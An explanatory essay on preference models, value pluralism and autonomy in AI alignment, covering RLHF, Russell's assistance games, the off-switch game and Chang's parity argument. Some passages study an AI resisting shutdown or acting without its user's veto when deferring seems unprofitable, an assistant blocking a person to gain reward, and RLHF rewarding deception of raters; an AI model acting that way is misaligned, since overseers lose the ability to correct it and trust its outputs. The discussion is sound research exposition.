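# Preference Models, Plural Values and Human Autonomy in AI

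## Background: preferences, plural values and autonomy

A preference model is a formal description of which options a person prefers to others. It can be a list of comparisons, a function that gives every option a number, or a neural network trained to predict which of two options people will pick. Economists have worked with such models for more than a century, and AI developers now use them to give machines their objectives. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this approach "preferentist" because it bases both its account of human values and its target for AI systems on preferences. They think that it dominates AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, and that it is mistaken.

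Two facts about people complicate preference models. People care about several things at once, often with no settled rate at which they would trade one for another. They also care about making their own choices, as well as about the outcomes. Defenders of preference models think a rich enough model can account for both facts, while critics think any model must leave out at least one.

### A patient and two treatments

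Suppose a patient must choose between two treatments. The doctors score each on the years of life it gives and the mobility it leaves, with mobility rated from 0 (bedbound) to 10 (unimpaired). Treatment A scores (8, 2), meaning eight years with very little walking. Treatment B scores (3, 7), or three years, most of them active. A slightly better version of A, called A+, scores (8.5, 2), which adds six months at the same mobility.

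The patient has an AI assistant with as much knowledge of the medical facts as the doctors have. It could explain the options and give advice, or it could choose for the patient.

### Preferences and their axioms

Decision theory starts from a single relation, "at least as good as", applied to pairs of options. The patient strictly prefers A to B if A is at least as good as B, by the patient's lights, and B is not at least as good as A. The patient is indifferent if each is at least as good as the other. If neither is, the two options are incomparable for that patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two axioms for this relation:

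- **Completeness.** For any options X and Y, X is at least as good as Y or Y is at least as good as X.
- **Transitivity.** If X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

Completeness rules out incomparability. Transitivity links judgements to one another: a patient who is indifferent between A and B, and who prefers A+ to A, must prefer A+ to B. (Many patients would not, and the small-improvement argument against completeness starts there.)

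The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X will pay a little for each swap, and after three swaps will have the original option and less money. Completeness is harder to assess because a lot depends on what a preference is. If preferences are just records of choice, they are automatically complete, since the patient has to choose one treatment or the other. If they are judgements about which option is more desirable, the patient may not have made one. Most philosophers and decision theorists hold the second view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and many of them deny that rationality demands a complete ranking. Most decision theorists do require that a person could fill the gaps without contradiction.

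Choices are also weak evidence about judgements. Dean (2015) points out in *Choice, Preferences and Utility* that an observer sees only the one option a person picked, not all the options the person thought equally good. If the observer allows for indifference, any pattern of single choices is consistent with the person being indifferent between all the options. A patient who took B may have preferred it, been indifferent, or found the two incomparable but had to choose one.

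The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes three kinds of gap in a preference ranking: those that can close in exactly one way, those that can close in several, and those that cannot close at all. A patient who has never seen what a mobility score of 2 looks like may only need to visit a rehabilitation ward to discover a preference they already had. Another may know everything about both lives and still be able to form a preference for either. An assistant that supplies more facts helps the first patient much more than the second.

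### What a utility function represents

Economists once took utility to be a quantity of pleasure and derived preferences from it. At the start of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that social scientists should confine themselves to people's rankings of options instead, because nobody could measure pleasure accurately. In modern usage, a utility function therefore only represents a ranking. It assigns each option a number so that one option's number is at least as high as another's exactly when the person finds the first at least as good as the second.

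For a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the ranking is complete and transitive. Only the order of the numbers has meaning. If the patient ranks A+ above A and A above B, the function can assign them 3, 2 and 1, or equally 900, 7 and 0.

The theorem does not guarantee that a patient has an exchange rate between values. Some patients do have one. If a patient's utility is years plus *w* times mobility, then *w* is the number of years that a point of mobility is worth, and it puts both values on a common scale. A scores 8 + 2*w* and B scores 3 + 7*w*, so A ranks above B if *w* is below 1, and B ranks above A if *w* is above 1. At *w* = 1 both score 10, and A+ beats them with 10.5. But a patient who always puts years first, and uses mobility only to break ties, also ranks the three treatments completely and transitively. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking,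 even though for this patient no gain in mobility would make up for losing a day of life.

Rankings of certain outcomes are not enough once treatments can fail. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern dealt with risk in 1944 by letting people rank lotteries, meaning options that yield different outcomes with known probabilities. They added two axioms:

- **Continuity.** If Y ranks between X and Z, some lottery over X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
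- **Independence.** If Y is at least as good as X, then it stays so when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with any third option.

They proved that a person's ranking of lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes that gives the same ranking when lotteries are ordered by expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

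Suppose a patient prefers A to B and B to a bad outcome D, which scores (1, 1). A surgeon offers an operation that leads to A if it succeeds and to D if it fails. If D has utility 0, A has utility 1, and the patient finds B exactly as good as the operation when its chance of success is 3/4, then B has utility 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, and 1, 4 and 5 would work equally well for D, B and A. On either scale, B lies three quarters of the way from D to A, and a ranking alone would not show this. The numbers do not measure an absolute level of value, and they cannot be used to compare one patient's utilities with another's.

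Assigning B a single utility requires the patient's preferences to be complete. Suppose the patient prefers the operation to B at a 95 per cent chance of success and prefers B at 50 per cent, but has no view on which is better between 60 and 90 per cent. Then no single number for B fits, and some theorists would use a set of utility functions instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists incommensurable goods among four major challenges to expected utility theory, along with unbounded value, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk.

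### From preferences to reward models

Machine learning adopted this apparatus and added noise. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as estimating hidden utilities from pairwise comparisons. Developers begin with a language model that has learned to follow instructions. They show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They use the answers to fit a reward model, which is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

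The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. For a prompt *x* and responses *y* and *z*,

P(*y* preferred to *z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *r*(*x*, *z*)

and *r* is the reward. Equal scores give each response a 50 per cent chance of being the favourite. A lead of one point gives the better response about 73 per cent, and a lead of two about 88. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes nothing.

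Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The standard method maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without the penalty, training tends to exploit the reward model's errors instead of improving the responses. Lambert (2025) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes imitating good examples and training on tasks with checkable answers. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model but still assumes that a reward function describes human preferences well, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe.

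One feature of this set-up that matters for plural values is that a reward model outputs a single real number. Given any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so the ranking the model induces is complete and transitive whatever the raters were like. Because completeness is built into the design, finding it in a trained model is not evidence about people.

Reward and utility also measure strength of preference differently. A gap in von Neumann–Morgenstern utility reflects the risks a person would run to get the better outcome. A gap in Bradley–Terry reward reflects how reliably people pick one response over the other. Suppose the patient's question goes to a thousand raters, who compare an answer recommending A with one recommending B and split evenly. The formula gives the two answers equal scores whether every rater thought them equally good, every rater was torn, or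 five hundred were certain of A and five hundred were certain of B.

### Plural values, in one person and between people

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values that do not reduce to one. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin gave its best-known modern statement in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He argued that human goals are many, "not all of them commensurable", and in constant rivalry. In his view, placing all values on one scale treats moral decisions as something a slide rule could make. He still held that a person's liberty must be weighed against equality, justice, happiness and security, and he defended compulsory schooling on those grounds. A defender of preference models can fairly ask whether the result of such weighing is anything other than a preference.

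Berlin thought that ends could collide in personal life as well as in society, and the two kinds of conflict need separate treatment. The patient would face the conflict between years and mobility even if nobody else existed. If the patient wants B and the patient's daughter wants A, the conflict is between people. Formally the cases look alike, because each involves combining several rankings, one per value or one per person, into an overall ranking. Steedman and Krause proved in 1986, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, that no rule for combining a person's rankings by separate aspects can meet four plausible conditions and always yield a complete and transitive ranking. Their theorem is closely related to the impossibility theorems about voting.

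The cases differ morally because a patient who chooses B has decided to give up five years, whereas when a system strikes a balance between patient and daughter, someone may lose out on terms they never agreed to. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, addresses this second kind of disagreement by looking for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse. Such principles might settle who gets to choose the treatment, but not which treatment to choose. Pooled training data blur the difference between the two cases. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), comparisons from many raters produce a score that depends on the sampling and the fitting method, rather than a neutral "human preference".

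Incommensurable values differ from incomparable options. Values are incommensurable when they have no common unit of exchange, and options are incomparable when a person neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Usage varies, though. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, and the 2025 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* both apply "incommensurable" to options. An older edition of the encyclopedia entry reserved "incommensurable" for abstract values and called concrete options "incomparable", which is clearer.

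Options can be comparable even when the values at stake are incommensurable. If years and mobility have no exchange rate, a treatment scoring (8, 7) is still better than one scoring (3, 2), because it scores higher on both. Options can also be comparable when neither is better on every value. *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF* quotes an example from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who takes justice and mercy to be incommensurable. In her example, a state policy of proportionate punishment still does more for a government's legitimacy than a traffic warden's mercy over one parking ticket. Pluralism about values therefore allows for incomparable options but does not guarantee them, so whether A and B are incomparable has to be argued separately.

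### Why choosing for oneself might matter

A person has autonomy when they govern their life by their own choices and values. People who agree that autonomy matters often mean different things by it.

Some people value autonomy because they think letting people choose for themselves leads to better results. A patient, for example, knows which activities they would lose at a mobility score of 2 and how much they would miss them. If an AI assistant came to predict the patient's satisfaction better than the patient could, this argument would start to favour letting the assistant choose.

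Others hold that choosing is good in itself, so three years that the patient chose are worth more, as part of a life, than the same three years chosen by someone else. Berlin at least partly shares this view. He called freedom an end in itself, but he also traced its importance to the conflict of values, and thought the freedom to choose between good things would lose its central place if people could have them all together. If choosing is good in itself, it keeps that value even when a person's choices can be predicted perfectly. But it is one good among others, and a large enough gain in health might outweigh it.

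Autonomy can also be a claim that others must respect. On this view, an assistant that imposes B wrongs the patient even if B is the better treatment and the patient cares little about choosing. Gabriel describes rights in general as individual claims that resist aggregation, citing Ronald Dworkin's image of rights as "trumps" and Robert Nozick's of "side-constraints" on the pursuit of good outcomes. Suppose overriding one patient would enable five others to make their own decisions. Someone who counts autonomous choice only as a good to promote has a reason to override the patient, but someone who thinks the patient has a claim will say that helping the five does not justify doing so.

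### What the two sides disagree about

Arguments over preference models often confuse three questions that can have different answers. One is whether a mathematical representation exists, either a single utility function or something richer, that records the patient's attitudes to A, B and A+ without distortion, including any refusal to rank them and any concern about who decides. Theorems can settle much of this.

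Another question is whether anyone could learn that representation from people. A form that makes the patient tick A or B cannot record that the two are incomparable, however many times the patient fills it in. Even if a model is suitable, the data may not be enough to identify it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of preferences in a varied group of raters, and that identifying it requires rankings of three or more responses.

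The last question is whether acting on the representation would respect the patient's values. The assistant could have an accurate model of the patient's preferences, including any gaps in them, and use it to pick B. The patient might still object that the model contains their ranking but not their reasons for it, or that the decision was not the assistant's to make. Proving that such a model exists answers neither objection, and more data would not answer the second.

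## The case that rich enough preference models can capture both

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the best-known advocate of building AI around human preferences. He agrees with the critics that nobody can write down a complete and correct objective for a machine. He proposes instead that machines remain uncertain about people's preferences, which he defines as broadly as possible, to include all of a person's values and any wish they have to run their own life.

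### Preferences over whole futures

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) describes human objectives as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A complete future is everything that happens from now on. For the patient, it would include the years and the mobility, but also who picked the treatment and whether the doctors told the truth. Russell wrote more plainly in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that preferences cover "everything you might care about, arbitrarily far into the future" (quoted in Li, 2021, *Free Will and Machines*).

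A utility function over such futures summarises how a person would trade things off, at rates that can vary. It does not imply that only one thing is valuable. Suppose a patient's utility is years multiplied by mobility, so that A scores 16 and B scores 21. Starting from A, this patient would give up as much as two years and eight months for one more point of mobility. Starting from B, they would give up only four and a half months. The function does not turn years and mobility into amounts of some third good, such as pleasure. It does rank every pair of treatments, and believers in incomparability reject that.

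A preference model can include the wish to choose for oneself in the same way, because "B, chosen by the patient" and "B, chosen by the assistant" are different futures. Take the patient for whom A has utility 1 and B has utility 0.75, and suppose that having someone else choose lowers the utility by 0.3. The patient misunderstands the options and is about to pick B. Imposing A would yield 0.7, while letting the patient pick B would yield 0.75, so the assistant should not impose A even though it is the better treatment for this patient. It should also explain the mistake, since A chosen by the patient has utility 1. But if losing the choice lowered the utility by only 0.2, imposing A would be better than letting the patient pick B, and people who regard autonomy as a claim will object to that.

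Russell applies this reasoning to whole societies. In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, he said that people do not want to depend on machines so much that they lose their own abilities and autonomy. A machine that served their preferences would therefore limit its help, and would sometimes tell people to tie their own shoelaces. He was less comfortable with where this leads when he spoke to Woodson, of the Carnegie Council, in 2020. He said it puts humanity in the position of a child whose parents know best, and that short-sighted people might insist on machines that always tie the laces. Someone can want help today and also want to stay capable in the long run. A model can include both preferences, but it has to weight them, and a machine that acts on the long-run preference is refusing what the person has just asked for.

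### Three principles and a game

Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* sets out three principles for designing machines:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell uses "behaviour" as broadly as "preference", to include choices, inaction, commands, requests, permissions, and even the objects and institutions people have built.

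Assistance games turn the principles into mathematics. In the simplest version there are two players, a person and an assistant, and both receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ, which stands for the person's preferences. The person knows θ and the assistant does not. A game runs as follows:

1. The assistant starts with a prior, which is a probability for each possible value of θ.
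2. The person acts. They might do part of a task, give an order or answer a question.
3. The assistant updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to values of θ that would have made that action likely.
4. The assistant takes the action with the highest expected reward. It counts later rounds too, so a question that earns nothing now can still be the best move.
5. Both players receive the reward, the situation changes, and they go back to step 2.

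In symbols, the players try to maximise the expected value of

Σ γ^(*t*−1) *R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜᴴ, *a*ₜᴿ; θ)

where *s* is the state of the world at time *t*, *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the actions of the human and the assistant (the "robot"), and γ is a discount on later rewards.

A person who knows that the assistant is learning may act differently than they would alone. Slides by Russell, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), give an example with paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ dollars to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ dollars. θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. The person first makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot, which starts by treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

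If the person were alone, they would make two staples, worth $1.02. But the robot would infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If the person makes one of each instead, they give up two cents at first, but the robot then makes 50 of each, for a total of $51.00. An observer who assumed that the person was maximising their immediate reward would misread the choice to make one of each. The robot interprets it correctly because its model of the person includes the fact that they are trying to teach it.

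RLHF can reward deception because raters can give high marks to an unhelpful answer that fools them, as Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) point out in *AssistanceZero*. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person really prefers, so the assistant gains nothing by fooling them. RLHF also usually scores one response at a time, which discourages clarifying questions.

### The off-switch calculation

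The best-known result about assistance games concerns whether a machine would let someone turn it off. A machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to resist, since it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human veto it. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility, but it does not know how much utility *U* the action would bring.

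Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Russell's book in which an AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. There is thus a 60 per cent chance that she would like it, in which case its value averages 30, and a 40 per cent chance that she would not, in which case it averages −20.

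| What the assistant does | Alice would like it (60%) | Alice would dislike it (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books at once | 30 | −20 | 10 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, and accepts a veto | 30 | 0 | 18 |

Asking is worth 8 more than booking at once, because it removes a 40 per cent chance of losing 20 on average. Whatever the numbers, deferring does at least as well on average as acting or switching off, provided the human vetoes exactly the bad actions. Deferring then yields *U* if *U* is positive and 0 otherwise, which is never less than the *U* from acting or the 0 from switching off. It is strictly better on average whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The incentive to defer therefore comes from the robot's uncertainty and shrinks to zero as the robot becomes sure.

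It can become very small long before that. Suppose the assistant thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is then worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. Neth shows that if Alice gives the wrong answer, or the assistant mishears her, more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, the assistant does better by booking without asking. In the first example, the same calculation shows that asking is better unless errors occur more than about 31 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept the general point, and say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

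Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that, when people make mistakes, a robot stays under their supervision only if it models its own uncertainty about their utilities. This is an advantage of Russell's design over an ordinary reward model, which gives only a single best guess. But the design protects Alice's veto as a means to better outcomes, so any value she places on deciding for herself would have to be included in *U*.

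### Making the games practical

For years the main complaint about assistance games was that nobody could solve them outside toy problems. The assistant has to plan while tracking every preference the person might have, and the number of possibilities grows very quickly. Laidlaw and colleagues note that earlier work considered fewer than twenty possible goals.

Their own test is a building task in the video game Minecraft. A person sees the plan of a house and builds it on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. The assistant can also place and break blocks, but it cannot see the plan. There are more than 10^400 possible plans. Both players gain a point for each correct change and lose a point for each wrong one.

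A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because placing blocks at random usually loses points. Even its best variant built only about 7 per cent of the house. AssistanceZero separates working out the plan from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by simulating many possible sequences of moves. One neural network predicts which block belongs in each position, what the person will do next, which of the assistant's own actions look promising and how well the game is likely to go. A search procedure then uses these predictions to choose an action.

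The assistant also needed a realistic simulated person to train with. The researchers recorded five people over 18 building sessions, trained a model to imitate them, and added some planning so that it built about as fast as a human. With this simulated partner, AssistanceZero built 26 per cent of the house and cut the partner's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert, much as developers train language models on good examples, built about 3 per cent.

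Real players rated AssistanceZero at 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The researchers also tried rewarding the standard algorithm only for its own correct moves. They warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might then earn more reward by stopping the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

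The experiment shows that a machine can handle a vast number of possible goals and act sensibly while uncertain about them. It does not test plural values, because every player had one complete plan and every block was either right or wrong.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to language models. Its system, REVOIR, keeps a short, weighted list of guesses, in ordinary language, about what the user wants. Before acting, it simulates the answers the user might give to a question and estimates how much they would improve its next action. It asks only if the improvement is worth the trouble to the user. In a test on household tasks, with language models playing the users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of users' preferences, against 44 per cent for a model trained specifically to ask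 clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Ordinary reasoning models did worse, and asked fewer questions the longer they reasoned. One of REVOIR's designers, Tan Zhi-Xuan, is also first author on *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, so researchers evidently can use assistance games without accepting that preferences are the basis of all value.

The theory has also progressed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which the person can reveal their goal with a single well-chosen action, so the whole game can be solved exactly. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, give the first efficient learning methods with guarantees for repeated games. Over time, the players' average reward is at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent,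 of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

Their guarantee allows preferences to change from round to round, but only if the changes do not depend on what the assistant does. They also prove that there are basic limits on learning to assist well when preferences can react to earlier rounds. Russell regards this as a serious open problem, since a machine might gradually shape people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

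### One value system or billions

Russell said he knew of nobody in alignment who believed in putting one universal set of values into a machine, though he is often accused of wanting to do so. He was responding to Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema*, who had written that no one conception of the good life suits all times and peoples, and who prints the response in *Human-Compatible AI*. By "value" Russell means roughly what economists mean by utility, or how desirable something is to someone, "from pizza to paradise". He proposes that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, using billions of separate models if necessary, and treat every prediction as uncertain. He notes that Facebook already keeps more than two billion individual profiles.

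He added that even a simple utilitarian AI, which maximises the sum of everyone's utilities, would respect plural values. If an action affected only people with communitarian values, the AI would judge it by those values, and likewise for individualists. When an action affects both groups, there must be trade-offs, whether an AI system, the United Nations or God makes the choice.

This answers the charge that programmers would impose their own morality, but it is a less complete account of conflict between people. Adding up utilities requires a common scale between people, which von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities lack. Russell lists comparing utilities between people as an unsolved problem. His slides cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that helps in part. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. If people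 agree about how likely different futures are, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of their utilities, but the theorem does not determine the weights.

### Acting already implies trade-offs

Russell's remark about trade-offs also applies to conflicts between one person's own values, where it is the strongest argument for modelling preferences. An assistant that recommends a treatment has to choose A or B. If it treats years and mobility as having a constant exchange rate, recommending A amounts to valuing a point of mobility at less than a year. The assistant behaves as though it had a rate, even if its designers never thought about one.

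Russell told Woodson that developers usually trained image-recognition systems to make as few mistakes as possible. With about 20,000 categories of object, there are some 400 million ways to mistake one thing for another, and nobody had written down how bad each would be. Training without that information treated all mistakes as equally bad, and Google suffered for it when its software labelled a human being as a gorilla.

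Inconsistent trade-offs can also be wasteful. Suppose an assistant managing a patient's care gives up two years of life for one point of mobility, then turns down three points of mobility that would have cost one year. Reversing both decisions would leave the patient with one more year and two more points of mobility. Whatever the patient thinks about how the two values relate, they have lost some of each for nothing. Designers who write down the rates at which the assistant trades one value for the other can find such errors, and patients can dispute the rates.

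Leaving every decision to the patient also has drawbacks, because questions take time and attention, and a sick person may have little of either. REVOIR makes this explicit by letting users set how much of a burden a question is to them.

The argument gives designers a good reason to state the trade-offs their systems make, but it does not show that the patient already has an exchange rate. An assistant could avoid waste by always valuing a point of mobility at six months, or by always valuing it at two years, and the argument does not favour either rate. Someone who finds A and B incomparable can accept that choosing means giving something up and still deny that any rate made the choice correct.

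### Preferences that behaviour does not show

Russell's first principle covers everything a person might care about, but his third makes behaviour the source of information about it, and people do not act on everything they care about. Li makes this point with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, which are desires to do things, and second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A drug addict may want the drug and take it every day, yet wish that this desire did not move them to act. A machine that learned only from the addict's behaviour would conclude that they preferred the drug, and might supply it. Its model would leave out the addict's view of how they want to live, which is central to their autonomy.

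The best reply is that behaviour is evidence of preferences and does not define them. In Russell's example, a machine that took every move by a losing chess player as a perfect expression of preference would conclude that the player wanted to lose, so it needs a model of how people make mistakes. An addict's behaviour also includes asking for help or telling a friend that they want to stop. Many books describe addicts who want to quit, and Russell told 80,000 Hours that machines can learn from books to form a general picture of human preferences before they interact with anyone.

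Li considers asking people about their second-order desires, but notes that some desires will always go unasked and unexpressed. The defence has to rely on uncertainty for these. Li imagines a news app that has learned that a user reads only liberal articles. If the app treats this preference as certain, it removes all other articles, and the user can't act on a later wish for a wider range of views. If it keeps some uncertainty, it still shows an occasional conservative article and can detect the change. Li suggests setting a permanent minimum level of uncertainty, say 5 per cent, or having the machine calculate what level would serve the user best. Russell reports a similar result for assistance games, in which even a robot with no information about a person's preferences will tend to take actions that widen the person's options.

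Uncertainty helps only with preferences the machine treats as possible. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero whatever the person does. AssistanceZero considers more than 10^400 plans, but all of them are arrangements of blocks, so no behaviour could count as evidence that a player would rather build the house alone. A machine meant to serve everything a person might care about would need a prior that includes second-order desires, the wish to decide for oneself, and perhaps the possibility that the person does not rank two options.

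## Hard choices: the case that values do not fit one scale

A utility function over complete futures can take account of almost anything a person cares about, but it still ranks every pair of futures. Ruth Chang, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, thinks that someone can know all the facts about two options, compare them, and correctly conclude that neither is better and that they are not equally good. If she is right, assigning each option a single number misdescribes what people value, however detailed the options are.

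### The small-improvement argument

Suppose the patient understands both treatments fully and asks which would make the rest of their life go better. The argument runs as follows:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, so A+ would be better than B.
5. Therefore A and B are not equally good, and none of the three usual relations holds between them.

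A+ is clearly better than A because it adds six months at the same mobility. The principle about equal options is also hard to reject, since equally good things should compare in the same way with everything else. The argument therefore depends on the patient's judgements about B. A patient torn between eight years with very little walking and three active years might well say that neither is better, and that an extra six months would not settle the choice.

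No exchange rate can reproduce those judgements. A and B score equally only if a point of mobility is worth exactly a year, and at that rate A+ scores higher than B. More complicated utility functions have the same problem, because if two options have equal scores, raising one score ranks that option above the other.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at a version of the argument as early as 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published one in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. In a well-known example from Joseph Raz, someone must choose between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, and slightly improving the legal career does not make it the better choice.

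In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) adds two precautions. The improvement must be big enough for the person to notice, so if six months falls within the patient's margin of error, the example should use nine. Every step must also compare the options in the same respect. If A+ were treatment A plus a cash gift, the patient might call it better than A while thinking the money irrelevant to the choice of treatment, and the argument would fail.

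### Parity

Many philosophers take the argument to show that A and B cannot be compared. Chang thinks they can, through a fourth relation she calls parity. She explains it through the difference in value between two options. If the difference favours A, then A is better. If it favours neither and is zero, the options are equally good. If it favours neither but is still more than zero, they are on a par. She thinks two options can be on a par when they are similar in overall value but very different in kind. One of her examples is a choice between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year.

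Options on a par count as incomparable in the formal sense, but Chang reserves the word for options that stand in no positive relation to each other.

Chang argues in small steps that A and B are comparable. She starts with a treatment that gives three years at a mobility of 2, which is clearly worse than B and therefore comparable with it. Adding one month at a time turns this treatment into A after sixty steps. Chang thinks one more month could never make a comparable pair incomparable, so she concludes that A is comparable with B. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". Removing one hair never seems to make a man bald, but removing enough of them does. In the same way, adding sixty months might make a comparable pair incomparable, though no single month seems to.

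In her chapter *Human in the Loop!* (2024), Chang distinguishes parity from similar-looking situations by asking when someone may toss a coin. She says a person may toss one if they do not know which option is better. They may also toss one if the options cannot be compared, because reason then does not apply to the choice. If the difficulty is that "better" is vague, the person may make the word precise in either direction. But she thinks parity by itself never permits a coin toss. When options are on a par, the person can instead commit to one, which she believes creates a new reason to choose it.

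This test is not decisive. Wang thinks that tossing a coin is fine when choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, even if neither is better and they are not equal. A coin toss does seem wrong for the patient, but someone who doubts that parity exists can agree and say that this could be because so much is at stake.

### Two charges against AI design

Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* summarises a 2025 talk in which Chang argued that AI designers make two mistakes about human values. They assume that, of any two options, either one is better or both are equally good. They also assume that a machine can pursue a value by pursuing a non-evaluative proxy for it.

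Reward models have the first assumption built in, but the harm this does is less obvious. If A and B are on a par, a machine that picks B has not picked the worse treatment. Chang replied to this objection in *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell. She compared the machine to well-meaning parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. Each choice may be reasonable, but the child ends up living the life the parents had in mind. On this account, the harm comes from who made the choice. Someone who values autonomy only because it leads to better results would have little reason to object to the machine's choice.

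Chang also said that if AI systems could not treat options as equal, their designers would obviously fix them. Reward models already come close to having this flaw, because two learned scores are almost never exactly the same, but the flaw does little harm when the options really are equal. Her comparison is persuasive only if choosing for people between options on a par harms them in a way that choosing between equal options does not.

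Chang separately objects to the use of proxies, which Chang thinks will always fail across a wide enough range of circumstances. For example, a hiring program might look for the best candidate by finding CVs that resemble those of current employees, and so mark people down for belonging to a different demographic group. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, describe several ways in which a measurable difference can fail to match the difference in value. A tenth car is worth much less to its owner than the first. A machine that lacks one part may be worthless as a machine, even if every other part is sound. Lying is usually bad, but not in a bluffing game. An extra point of mobility might matter enormously to the patient if it meant getting to the bathroom alone, but hardly at all if it meant walking slightly faster.

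These examples count against adding up measurements, but a neural network can learn much more complicated relationships. Laitinen and Sahlgren accept that two situations alike in every descriptive respect are also alike in value, so a function from descriptions to values could exist. They conclude that training data must include evaluative judgements. RLHF supplies some, because raters say which response is better. The objection is therefore stronger against the program that matches CVs than against a reward model, though what a reward model learns from its raters may not hold in unfamiliar situations. Chang recommends "value-based" AI that works directly with evaluative facts. She thinks each such system would have to be small and specialise in a distinct kind of normative problem.

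### The Parity Model

Chang is now trying to build systems that recognise hard choices. She leads the Parity Model project with Nick Hawes, director of the Oxford Robotics Institute. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, the project was one of 20 chosen from more than 300 applications for seed grants of up to £200,000.

*The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes two applications. One is a recruitment system whose programmers give it evaluative criteria. When it finds that two candidates are on a par, it alerts the hiring committee instead of ranking them. The committee decides which values matter most in that case, and that decision also shapes how the algorithm works in future. The other is an app based on a large language model. A user describes a decision, and the app judges whether it is a hard choice, goes through the values at stake,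 and asks what the user might commit to.

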